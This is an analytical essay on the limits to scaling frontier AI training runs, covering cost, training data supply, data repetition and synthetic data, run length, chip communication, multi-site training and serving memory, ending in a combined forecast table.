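Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, reaches a limit from prices alone. He calculated that the computing power of the largest training system was growing 3.55-fold a year, while performance per dollar improved only about 1.4-fold. Higher spending had to supply the rest. By his estimate a frontier training system would cost $22 to 28 billion in 2026, $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He called the second price borderline plausible and thought the third would probably not happen unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. Funding would therefore stop growing by about 2029, and training compute would then grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, at 1.4-fold a year. (He expected natural text to run short at around the same time.)

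Commenters on the essay thought the estimate of 1.4-fold growth a year was too low. One argued that once investment stopped rising, chip designers would have to accept lower profits and more factories would still open, so computing power might grow about 1.56-fold a year. Nesov replied that removing the profit margins could cut the price of a system by at most 60%, a one-time gain equal to 2.8 years of progress at the slower rate.

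Nesov's prices now look low. He counted $4 million per rack with everything included, whereas Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, for a slightly newer model of rack, come to $7 million. At that rate, OpenAI's Abilene site, which Nesov priced at $22 to 28 billion, would cost $39 to 49 billion. If spending on the largest system grows 2.35-fold a year, as he assumed, his limit would arrive about eight months earlier.

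Revenue has changed much more than the estimated costs. When Nesov wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic had recently passed a combined $7 billion a year, and by autumn 2026 they were earning about $118 billion a year. Amazon alone expects to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, so a $140 billion system in 2028 no longer looks borderline. The $770 billion system would still be much harder to fund, since it would cost slightly more than the four largest spenders' combined capital budgets for this year.

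Nesov did not say how much revenue would count as a transformative success, but the earlier calculation gives a rough figure. If a $770 billion system were a third of one developer's computing power, the developer would spend about $400 billion a year on compute and would need about $670 billion in annual revenue. Anthropic would have to double its revenue every year until early 2030 to reach that.

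The fifth threefold generation would cost $370 billion, which is between the price Nesov accepted and the one he doubted. It seems affordable if at least one developer keeps roughly doubling its revenue through 2029. Anthropic's revenue growth was well above that pace in the third quarter, and OpenAI's was well below it in the autumn. If both companies fell below it in 2027, when the order has to be placed, the training run would probably be delayed by several years while its developer waited for chips to get cheaper.

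## Counting the training data

Larger training runs need more text as well as more chips. Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* predicted that natural text (text written by people) would run short by about 2029, around the time funding would stop growing. Testing this means choosing a ratio r of training tokens to parameters, calculating how many tokens the run needs, and comparing that number with the stock of natural text.

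The second step follows from C = 6ND. Replacing N with D / r and solving for D gives:

D = √(r × C / 6)

DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, after five generations that each triple training compute, a model would have 45 trillion parameters and need √(20 × 2.43e29 / 6) = 9.0e14 tokens, or 900 trillion. The table shows how many trillions of tokens would be needed at three ratios.

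| Training compute | 20 tokens per parameter | 120 | 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e27 FLOP (GPT-6 Astra) | 58 | 140 | 200 |
| 2.4e29 FLOP | 900 | 2,200 | 3,100 |
| 1e32 FLOP | 18,000 | 45,000 | 63,000 |

The amount of text needed grows with the square root of compute, so a generation with three times the compute of the last needs only 1.7 times as much text. The square root also reduces the effect of an error in the ratio, since a ratio 12 times higher raises the amount needed by a factor of only 3.5.

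A ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is probably too low. Nesov notes that Meta measured 40 as the best ratio for Llama 3 at 4e25 FLOP. DeepMind's fitted constants imply a ratio of about 190 at 1e27 FLOP. The ratio rises with compute, so a 2.4e29 FLOP run would need 3,600 trillion tokens.

### Why sparse models use more data

The higher ratios in the table are for mixture-of-experts models. Each layer in these models has many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. A model that uses one expert in 32 has a sparsity of 1:32, while a dense model uses all its parameters for every token.

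In *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), Abnar, Shah and colleagues trained models of varying sparsity at Apple, with compute budgets from 3e19 to 1e21 FLOP. At each budget, the best sparse models had more total parameters but fewer active parameters than the best dense models. With fewer active parameters, each token takes less compute, so the same budget covers more text, and the larger total lets the model learn more from that text. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same pattern at five other budgets.

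Nesov inferred from Apple's results that the best ratio of tokens to active parameters is about three times the dense ratio at 1:8 sparsity and six times at 1:32. Multiplying Llama 3's ratio of 40 tokens per parameter by these factors gives 120 and 240.

Separate experiments in *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) roughly support this. The paper fits formulas for the best model size and amount of data, using models with about one expert in 13 active. At 3e20 FLOP, the top of the range tested, the best sparse model trains on 1.6 times as many tokens as the best dense one and does 1.6 times less computation per token, so its ratio is about 2.6 times as high. That is a little below Nesov's range, but the gap between sparse and dense models widens as compute grows.

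A sparse model does not necessarily need more text than a dense one to reach the same quality. Tian and colleagues also trained a sparse model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense one with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model matched the dense one with less than a seventh of the compute. Sparse models make better use of extra text than dense ones, so a shortage of text would reduce what their developers gain from using the saved compute for a longer run.

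### The stock of text

In its 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens after removing duplicates. The count could be as low as 100 trillion if it covers only existing collections such as Common Crawl, or as high as 3,000 trillion if it includes private data. Epoch AI expected the indexed web to grow by 50% by 2030, to about 750 trillion tokens.

Rearranged as C = 6D² / r, the formula gives the largest training run that a stock of data can support at the chosen ratio. A stock of 500 trillion tokens can support a run of 7.5e28 FLOP at a ratio of 20, but only 6e27 FLOP at 240.

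Much of the text on the web is too low in quality to train on. Filtering for FineWeb, a public dataset, removed about 85% of the tokens. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a stricter dataset, DCLM-Baseline, keeps 2.4% of a raw pool of 280 trillion tokens, or about 7 trillion. Filtering 750 trillion tokens at these rates would leave about 110 trillion and 18 trillion, respectively. Both figures are somewhat too low, because part of what the filters remove is duplicate text that Epoch AI had already left out.

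Developers can also filter less strictly when they run short of text. Jha and colleagues found that one pass over unfiltered text produced better models than 32 passes over the strictly filtered version, and they expect something in between to work best.

Epoch AI judged that copyright would not greatly reduce the total, because individual authors would struggle to prove that a developer had used their work, and large publishers could sell licences. Copyright could remove a larger share of the best material, such as books and news. Websites can also block AI companies' crawlers, but developers still have the text they collected earlier, so blocking mostly reduces the supply of new text, which grows slowly anyway.

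The largest training sets that developers have disclosed are much smaller than the web. Nesov lists 36 trillion tokens for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, both from 2025. Willison (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling, released in July 2026, on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Inkling has 41 billion active parameters, so it trained on about 1,100 tokens per active parameter. Developers often exceed the most compute-efficient ratio for training, as here, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

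Epoch AI's most quoted figure is much higher, at 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion usable tokens by 2030. That is enough for training runs of 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter. At 240 tokens per parameter, the same stock supports runs one-twelfth the size, from 5e27 to about 2e31 FLOP.

To illustrate the top of the range, Epoch AI starts with 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 4 quadrillion of images and video. It doubles the total for growth by 2030, removes 80% as low quality, and counts ten passes over the remaining 2.4 quadrillion. The 20 quadrillion therefore already includes video and repeated passes, so adding video or multiplying by several passes would count the same data twice.

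### How a shortage first appears

Scaling can continue after the need for text exceeds the stock. The formula gives the best amount of text for a run, and a developer with less can use the compute to train a larger model. DeepMind's constants give a rough estimate of how much the shortage would hurt performance. The table compares a 1e27 FLOP run that has all the text it needs with 2.4e29 FLOP runs that have different amounts of fresh text.

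| Tokens available | Parameters | Predicted fall in loss | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,600 trillion (the best amount) | 11 trillion | 0.044 | 100% |
| 900 trillion | 45 trillion | 0.041 | 93% |
| 500 trillion | 81 trillion | 0.038 | 86% |
| 200 trillion | 200 trillion | 0.030 | 70% |

A run with a seventh of the best amount of text still delivers 86% of the gain. The first effects of a shortage are therefore a lower return per unit of compute and a model that is several times larger and more expensive to run. The formula leaves out overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. That risk grows as text gets scarcer and the model gets larger, so the last row is the least reliable.

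### Repeating text

The simplest remedy is to train on the same text several times. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes and compared each with models trained on fresh text. Tokens in a second pass were worth 0.87 to 1.02 of fresh ones. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to half after a number of passes R that depended on the ratio of total training tokens to parameters:

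R ≈ 2.7 × (D / N)^0.24

This gives about 5.5 passes at a ratio of 20 and ten at 240. At those pass counts, repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones, so 5.5 passes are worth about 3.3 times the original text (1 + 4.5 / 2), and ten passes are worth 5.5 times.

Chai and Xiong found that, with a fixed body of text, more compute eventually makes the model worse. With half a billion unique tokens, the predicted best run used 2.6e18 FLOP to train 164 million parameters for 5.3 passes over the text. With a billion, it used 1.0e19 FLOP to train 297 million parameters for 5.6 passes. Twice the text therefore supports about four times the compute, and the limit in FLOP is roughly ten times the square of the number of unique tokens. For 100 trillion tokens, the limit would be 1e29 FLOP. This extrapolates over five orders of magnitude in text, so it can only suggest the rough scale, but it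 does suggest that repetition cannot support unlimited growth.

The best number of passes for a large model is also unclear. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, conclude that the usual advice of four passes holds only for models of around 3 billion parameters, and that larger models or higher ratios call for fewer. Chai and Xiong found that higher ratios have the opposite effect. They argue that inferring a token's value from a fitted curve, as Qin and colleagues did, turns tiny errors in loss into large errors in value. Chai and Xiong's direct comparison seems more trustworthy on this point, though neither team's main experiments went beyond 600 million parameters.

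*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) compared making more passes over the same data with training a larger model. With 500 million unique tokens and 2e19 FLOP, a model of 2.2 billion parameters trained for three passes did better than one of 700 million trained for ten, with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 17.7 against 20.4.

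Repeating training text harms sparse models more than dense ones. In the smallest models that Jha and colleagues trained, dense ones could be trained on the same text about eight times with little harm, while sparse ones with the same number of active parameters began to degrade at four. At 32 passes, the sparse models were worse than the dense ones. The damage depended on total parameters, which is a problem for frontier developers because the sparse designs that gain most from extra text also overfit soonest. A developer short of text could use a less sparse model, as *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) recommends for reasoning, but would lose some of the savings in compute.

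Developers have long repeated part of their data in large training runs. GPT-3 trained for 3.4 passes over Wikipedia and less than one over its web text. That doesn't show how well repeating a whole frontier dataset five or ten times would work. In the comments on *Slowdown After 2028*, one reader suggested that datasets of tens of trillions of tokens already repeat the same ideas in different words, so exact repeats might lose their value sooner. Nesov replied that ordinary scaling laws already include the diminishing value of such text, but neither had evidence from datasets of that size.

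### Regularisation and ensembles

Regularisation techniques discourage memorising. One, weight decay, pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. Another, dropout, switches off random parts of the model. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay to ten times its usual strength cut their measure of overfitting by about 70%. With strong enough dropout, Jha and colleagues' sparse models beat dense ones even after 64 passes, but they did not catch up with models trained on fresh text.

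Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get from 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. For their largest models, the best weight decay was over 30 times the standard strength. They then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Extrapolating to unlimited compute, they estimated that combining strong weight decay with ensembling would require 5.17 times less text than the standard method. Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but a single model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the benefit.

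The compute that a stock of text can support rises with the square of its size, so using data 5.17 times as efficiently would support 27 times the compute, enough for three generations that each triple it. In a second test, on mathematical text, an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens beat the default method trained on 73 billion. These gains are large and require no new text, but the main experiments used hundreds of thousands of times less text than a frontier run. There is no public evidence yet that the gains last at that scale.

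### Images and video

Epoch AI estimated that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, this data would add roughly 400 trillion tokens. The figure of 22 is a guess about future efficiency. One current model uses 1,024 tokens per image, and at that rate the same data would yield almost fifty times as many tokens. Token counts are therefore a poor measure of how much a model can learn from images.

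Inkling shows that developers can train on tens of trillions of tokens of mixed data, but not that video can replace missing text. Epoch AI found little research on whether visual data improves language skills. Transcribing the speech in videos avoids that uncertainty but yields fewer tokens. Even if every second of online video contained speech at 150 words a minute, the transcripts would total only about 33 trillion tokens.

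Text and visual data together might amount to 1,150 trillion tokens by 2030. If filtering kept 15%, as it did for FineWeb, about 170 trillion would remain. Training on these 5.5 times would be worth about as much as training once on 560 trillion fresh tokens, but a run of 2.4e29 FLOP needs 900 trillion at the lowest ratio. Using DeepMind's constants, the run would still achieve about 85% of the full gain if visual tokens were as useful as text. Extrapolating Chai and Xiong's results suggests that more compute would stop helping at about 3e29 FLOP, just beyond the fifth generation of threefold compute growth.

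Natural data would not be enough for five tenfold generations, even in Epoch AI's high case of 2.4 quadrillion filtered tokens. Repeating those tokens in training would be equivalent to having 8 to 13 quadrillion unique tokens, but a 1e32 FLOP training run needs at least 18 quadrillion.

### Synthetic text

Going further would require model-written text. The cheapest kind paraphrases existing documents. Qin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which rephrased web pages made pretraining about three times as fast, or five to ten times as fast when they made up around 30% of the mixture. Other researchers have extended the method to trillions of tokens, so it is one of the better-tested remedies.

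Their own results are less encouraging. They had a small model write up to 16 versions of each document and found that the benefit of adding versions levelled off, sooner for larger models. Extrapolating their formula suggests that paraphrasing would not help models with 7 billion parameters or more. But they trained no model larger than 600 million parameters, and the model that wrote the paraphrases had only 1.7 billion. A stronger model could add explanations and reasoning that the original documents lack.

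Epoch AI considered this more ambitious kind, in which a model reasons at length before writing each passage. If a new model with N parameters is trained with ten times the compute of the model that writes its data, the older model has about 3.2 times fewer parameters. Writing a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, and the reasoning multiplies that by ten, so producing D tokens takes 2 × 10 × (N / 3.2) × D, or about 6.3ND. Training on them takes 6ND. Synthetic data would roughly double the total compute, which is less than the threefold increase of one generation. Chip time would more than double, because chips run at lower utilisation when they generate text.

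Synthetic text can also make models worse. A model reproduces common patterns more faithfully than rare ones, and it passes on its own mistakes. If each generation learns mainly from the output of the last, rare knowledge can disappear and errors can build up, which is called model collapse. Checking the text and keeping human writing in the mixture reduce the risk. Checking works well for code and mathematics, where a program can test the answer, but spending more compute on an unreliable check may bring little improvement. In 2024 Epoch AI had seen no successful use of its more ambitious method in frontier pretraining, and it left all synthetic data out of its estimate.

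### Reinforcement-learning tasks

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data by attempting tasks. The developer supplies the tasks and a verifier, such as a test suite, that checks whether an answer is correct. This remedy has the best evidence at large scale, since developers already use it for a substantial part of frontier training.

Reinforcement learning also reduces the need for text. If it took up half of a 2.4e29 FLOP run, pretraining would need about 640 trillion tokens at a ratio of 20 tokens per active parameter, or 2,200 trillion at 240. But the reinforcement learning half would need many tasks. At the higher ratio, the model would have 9 trillion active parameters. Generating and learning from each token would take about 8 FLOP per parameter, so half of the run would cover some 1,650 trillion tokens of attempts. If each attempt took 100,000 tokens and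 the model made 1,000 attempts at each task, the developer would need over 16 million tasks with reliable verifiers.

Such tasks are easiest to make in mathematics and programming. In 2025 Nesov saw no public evidence that the resulting skills carried over far beyond those fields. Extending the method to medicine, law or management means paying experts to write tasks and judge answers. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue expects AI developers to be spending over $100 billion a year on data by 2030. That would be a quarter to a half of what a developer able to train the fifth threefold generation would spend on compute each year.

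## Checking training time, data exchange between chips, and serving

A developer with enough power, chips, money and text still has to finish training a model before it goes out of date. The chips must also exchange data fast enough to work as one machine, and the model must be cheap enough to serve to customers.

### How long a run should last

Running the same chips for twice as long doubles training compute. But a competitor that starts later can use better chips and methods, and may overtake a very long run before it ends.

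Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this trade-off into a formula. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and release date, and starts training L years before that date with the best chips and methods then available. If those improve at a continuous rate g, the useful compute by the release date is proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI later estimated that training methods become three times as efficient each year and that chips do 1.35 times as much computation per dollar. Adding the natural logarithms of the two factors gives g = 1.4, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Chips have improved faster since 2023, by 49% a year, and at that rate the best length is 8 months. The 2022 study had a limit of 14 to 15 months because it assumed slower progress in methods, based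 on an estimate from computer vision. If AI-assisted research made methods six times as efficient each year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length would fall below six months.

A developer with a growing budget has less reason to delay a training run until it has more money for chips if it can add them during the run. In a May 2026 update, Sevilla and colleagues calculated that, with the study's older growth rates, the best run length is 10.2 months if the developer can add chips and 6.5 months if it can't.

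The peak of the formula is quite flat. With g at 1.4, runs of six months and of a year both achieve 94% of the best result, and a 17-month run still achieves 74%. Extra time stops helping at roughly nine months, and running somewhat longer lowers the result only slightly.

Developers do not seem to choose run lengths this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* compared the theory with data on 95 past runs. The average run used chips 2.5 years out of date, and the longest lasted six months. The theory also doesn't account for developers keeping their chips afterwards, which makes a short run on many chips cheaper than the formula implies. Epoch AI replied that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the disadvantages of a late release, but that a limit of about a year should still roughly hold. By both sides' estimates, runs much longer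 than a year are unlikely.

Epoch AI estimates that training runs, which are getting 1.4 times longer each year, will reach 8.6 months in May 2027, although any date from August 2025 to September 2029 is plausible. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Five generations that each use three times the compute of the last would then take 4.3 years instead of 3.4, and five tenfold generations would take 9 years instead of 7.2. Developers could make up the difference only by using more chips at once.

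Training runs could still be somewhat longer. If GPT-6 Astra trained for about four months, a run of 8.6 months on the same chips would do slightly more than twice the work, which is less than one threefold generation. For the fifth threefold generation, extending the run from 180 days to 8.6 months would cut the number of H100s needed from 39 million to 27 million.

### How developers split a run over many chips

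Training proceeds in steps, one for each batch of text. Each step uses the parameters updated by the previous step, so it can't start until that step finishes.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, describe four ways to divide the work within a step:

- Data parallelism gives several groups of chips a copy of the model each and a share of the batch. The groups average their results at the end of the step.
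- Tensor parallelism cuts the large matrices inside a layer into blocks. The chips have to combine partial results after each multiplication, which takes a lot of communication.
- Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different chips, which pass their results along. To keep the later chips from standing idle, the developer cuts the batch into small pieces and sends them through one after another.
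- Expert parallelism puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips.

Large runs combine these methods because the communication each one requires grows quickly when it is pushed too far. Even so, adding chips eventually makes each one less efficient, because its share of the work shrinks. If a chip's share of a multiplication is a cube with sides of length d, the arithmetic grows with d³ but the data moving in and out grows only with d². Halving the sides divides the arithmetic by eight but the data by only four, so the chip spends more of its time waiting. An H100 working in 8-bit arithmetic needs matrices of roughly 900 by 900 to avoid waiting for its own memory, and the links between servers are much slower than that memory.

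Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that three-month training runs on H100s become seriously inefficient above about 2e28 FLOP for dense models and 7e28 FLOP for sparse ones, with utilisation falling below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. Larger runs are still possible, but they need disproportionately more chips.

### The shortest possible training step

Delays set a firmer limit than bandwidth. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for one matrix multiplication on an Nvidia A100. Messages between chips take a similar time, so they allow 9 microseconds for each multiplication and its communication. In a model with 100 layers, each step has about 400 multiplications that must run in sequence, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, however many chips share the work.

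Three months allows 2.2 billion such steps. At 4 million tokens per batch, that is 8.6e15 training tokens, which suits a model of 4.3e14 parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Under the 6ND rule, this training run takes about 2e31 FLOP. This limit is the latency wall, and adding chips does not raise it.

Larger batches do move it, because the run then needs fewer steps. Each update is an estimate from a sample of text, and a larger sample makes the estimate more accurate. Once it is accurate enough, more text adds little. The study uses this formula for the improvement from one step:

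improvement = maximum improvement / (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

A batch of the critical size achieves half the maximum progress per training step. Doubling the batch achieves two thirds of the maximum, and doubling it again achieves four fifths, so each doubling takes twice the computation per step but yields much less than twice the progress.

The critical size grows as models improve, but researchers disagree about how fast. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows with the sixth root of training compute, which means inefficiency starts at 2e28 FLOP. If it grows with roughly the cube root, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported, inefficiency would start at 3e33 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call that "rather optimistic".

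Later evidence falls between the two. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, DeepSeek trained its V3 model with batches of up to 63 million tokens, 16 times the 4 million in the calculation above. In the best public work Epoch AI found, the critical batch size grows with the square root of the number of training tokens, or about the fourth root of compute. Extrapolating this trend gives 1.1 billion tokens per batch for a run on 2,000 trillion tokens.

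The table shows how long each step can last if the run has to finish in 180 days, at 20 tokens per parameter.

| Training compute | Batches of 4 million tokens | Batches of the extrapolated size |
|---|---|---|
| 1e27 FLOP (GPT-6 Astra) | 1.1 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 2.4e29 FLOP | 69 milliseconds | 13 seconds |
| 1e32 FLOP | 3.5 milliseconds | 2.9 seconds |

The 1e32 FLOP run has plenty of time per step with large batches, but with small ones it has slightly less than the 3.6-millisecond minimum and so could not finish. The fifth threefold generation has comfortably more than the minimum in both cases. Deeper models would raise the minimum in proportion to their number of layers, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their closed-form estimates could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude.

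### What faster links change

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also simulated better hardware. NVLink is Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, which in their H100 servers joined only eight.

| Hardware | Inefficiency starts at (dense) | Inefficiency starts at (sparse) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 servers | 2e28 FLOP | 7e28 FLOP |
| Delays cut tenfold | 1e29 FLOP | 7e28 FLOP |
| NVLink speed across the whole cluster | 4e29 FLOP | 7e29 FLOP |
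| Both improvements | 5e31 FLOP | 1e32 FLOP |

The limit for a cluster of Nvidia's Blackwell chips is probably somewhere between those in the first and third rows. Each rack joins 72 GPUs by NVLink, which moves the limit towards the third row, but separate racks still communicate over slower networks. Blackwell chips are also about 2.5 times as fast, so they need more data per second to stay busy.

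Longer training runs raise the limit more, because in the study's formula it grows with the square of the training time. Going from three months to 180 days roughly quadruples it, to 8e28 FLOP for dense models and 2.8e29 for sparse ones. If each generation uses three times the compute of the last, the fifth would need 2.4e29 FLOP, which would just fit as a sparse model even on H100s. With tenfold growth, the third generation would already exceed these limits, at 1e30 FLOP, and the fifth would need either the larger batches or both faster links and much shorter delays.

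### Training across several sites

A 9 GW training run may need several sites because few places can supply that much power. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre through optical fibre, which is too slow for the constant exchanges of tensor parallelism. Data parallelism suits distant sites better because the sites need to communicate only once per step.

Epoch AI modelled an example with 23 sites along 4,800 kilometres of fibre in the eastern United States, using 10 GW for a run of 5e28 FLOP. The model has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run takes 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. After each step the sites exchange their updates, which takes about 220 milliseconds over a connection of 6 petabits per second (30 times the capacity of one large transatlantic cable). The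 signal's travel time accounts for only 24 of those milliseconds. Even if no computation overlaps with the exchanges, they would lengthen a 100-day run by less than five days. The network would cost $410 million, under 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

Scaling this example up to 2.4e29 FLOP over 180 days, at 240 tokens per active parameter, gives a model about three times as large and training steps of around 7 seconds. The run would need about twice the bandwidth, which is still cheap compared with a $370 billion system.

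The weakest assumption is again the batch size. If the largest useful batch stayed at DeepSeek's 63 million tokens, each step in the original example would last 0.27 seconds, and the 220-millisecond exchange would nearly double the training time. The developer could shorten the exchange by buying more bandwidth, but only moving the sites closer together would reduce the 24 milliseconds of travel time.

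Another approach is to communicate less often. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a Google system in which separate groups of chips train for longer between exchanges and do not wait for one another. Google used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In simulations with eight data centres, the system needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism. When hardware failed often, the system spent 88% of its time on useful training, compared with 27% for ordinary data parallelism. Models trained this way scored 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training.

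Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's analysis leaves out failures, which matter in very large clusters. Google's system can also mix chips of different ages in one run, which would make it easier to add new chips midway. But a frontier model is hundreds of times larger than the one Google trained across regions, so the loss in quality at that scale is unknown.

Frontier developers already train across more than one building or site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists GPT-4.5 as trained by OpenAI across many locations, and Google split the Gemini 2.5 run between nearby buildings. Nvidia has added multi-site training to its software and tested it on a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Reinforcement learning is even easier to spread across sites, because they can generate attempts at tasks with little communication between them.

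Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies to build the largest single campuses they can and to link sites mainly beyond 10 GW. Using several sites requires more permits and engineering and adds points of failure. It also doesn't ease a chip shortage, since distributed training "does not add chips", according to RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute*. Volunteers' computers are unlikely to make up the shortage. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* concludes that projects using them are growing about twentyfold a year but probably won't gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

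### Why a model has to fit its chips

A developer that can train a very large model may still be unable to serve it at a reasonable price. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models serving in two stages. First, the chips process the user's whole prompt in parallel and store the results for each token in a cache. Then they generate the answer one token at a time. For each new token, they must read the model's parameters and that conversation's cache from memory, so memory speed usually limits how fast they can generate the answer.

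Epoch AI's example is Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 GPUs can read 576 terabytes per second, so reading all the parameters once takes 0.87 milliseconds. All the users on the rack share each read, so the cost per token falls as more users join. With 8,000-token prompts, the cost stops falling at about 870 users, when arithmetic becomes the limit. With 25,000-token prompts, it stops falling at about 130 users. After allowing for inefficiency, Epoch AI estimates that a rack generates about 400,000 tokens per second with the shorter prompts.

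Sharing works well only if the parameters and caches all fit in the memory of one tightly linked group of chips. If they don't, data has to cross slower links for every token. A model that only just fits leaves little space for caches, so fewer users share each pass and each pays more. The table shows the largest model that fits if half the memory goes to parameters.

| Group of chips | Memory | Largest model at 8 bits | Largest model at 4 bits |
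|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s in a server | 0.64 terabytes | 0.3 trillion parameters | 0.6 trillion |
| 72 GB200s in a rack | 13.4 terabytes | 6.7 trillion | 13 trillion |
| 72 GB300s in a rack | 20.7 terabytes | 10 trillion | 21 trillion |

The H100 server and the GB200 rack both take about 23 milliseconds to read their whole memory once. The rack can therefore serve a model 21 times as large at about the same speed per user. When the memory is full, that speed is at most 43 tokens per second, and inefficiency lowers it further. Developers can raise the speed with speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them in a single pass. Epoch AI estimates that this triples the speed.

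### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, when most of this work still ran on eight-GPU servers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) describes it as "a very large and compute-intensive model" and not a replacement for the cheaper GPT-4o. Fortune (2025) reported that it cost 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o. OpenAI was unsure whether to keep offering it to outside developers long term.

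Customers got too little for that price. GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. But on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of real programming problems, it scored 38.0%, while o3-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI had trained to reason, scored 61.0%.

OpenAI could have tried to give GPT-4.5 the same reasoning training, but serving costs made that harder too. A model writes huge numbers of attempts during reinforcement learning, and each attempt costs more with a larger model. OpenAI instead built GPT-5 with a smaller pretraining run and more post-training.

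Serving cost is a weaker explanation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI mentions it only as another possible reason, after post-training gains and pressure to release quickly. It points out that OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it by training a smaller model to imitate it.

### Larger models in 2026

By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold about 48,000 GB200 and GB300 racks, enough to make models with several trillion parameters practical for many users. Larger models returned in 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos and perhaps Astra, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed. The timing suggests that the new racks helped, though the supply of training chips also grew over the same period.

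Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks with tools) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore serve almost 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year before. The models' long histories fill the chips' memory with caches, and SemiAnalysis notes that operators have to move some of this data to slower storage.

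Larger models use up part of that gain. If training compute grows fivefold a year and parameters grow with its square root, each token takes 2.2 times as much computation as the year before. With 4.6 times the capacity, the newest model can then produce only about twice as many tokens. Demand seems to be growing much faster. Epoch AI's rough indicators, which include the number of tokens Google processes, have risen about tenfold a year. Developers will probably keep the largest models for customers who pay high prices and give everyone else smaller ones.

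Memory also has to grow. By the same square-root rule, five threefold generations increase parameters 16-fold. A model that fills half a GB200 rack today would grow to about 200 trillion parameters and need 100 terabytes at 4 bits, not counting caches. The step in memory from an H100 server to a GB200 rack was more than 16-fold, so another such step by 2030 is plausible. Five tenfold generations would increase parameters 316-fold, which would take two such steps.

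A shortage of text would make serving even harder by pushing developers towards larger models. Distillation can ease the problem, because the developer then needs the large model only to train a smaller one for customers.

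## Combining the limits into a forecast

The simplest way to combine the limits is to calculate the largest training run that each one allows and take the smallest. Whichever limit gives that figure is the binding limit.

Two threefold generations multiply compute by nine, nearly as much as one tenfold generation, so the two readings stay close at first and one table can cover both. "Clear" means a leading developer could probably get what the run needs by the date shown. "Slows" means the limit makes the run later, more expensive or less useful. "Stops" means even a dominant developer could not get enough of what the run needs by that date.

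| | 1e28 FLOP | 1e29 | 2.4e29 | 1e30 | 1e31 | 1e32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold generation | 2nd | 4th | 5th | | | |
| Tenfold generation | 1st | 2nd | | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
| Date at fivefold growth a year | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 | Early 2030 | End of 2030 | Mid-2032 | Late 2033 |
| Returns (reducible loss removed) | 30%, slows | 51%, slows | 57%, slows | 65%, slows | 76%, slows | 83%, slows |
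| Power | 0.7 GW, clear | 5 GW, slows | 9 GW, slows | 28 GW, slows | 176 GW, stops | 1,100 GW, stops |
| Chips (share of world stock) | 2%, clear | 5%, clear | 7–10%, slows | 20%, slows | Nearly all, stops | Four times the stock, stops |
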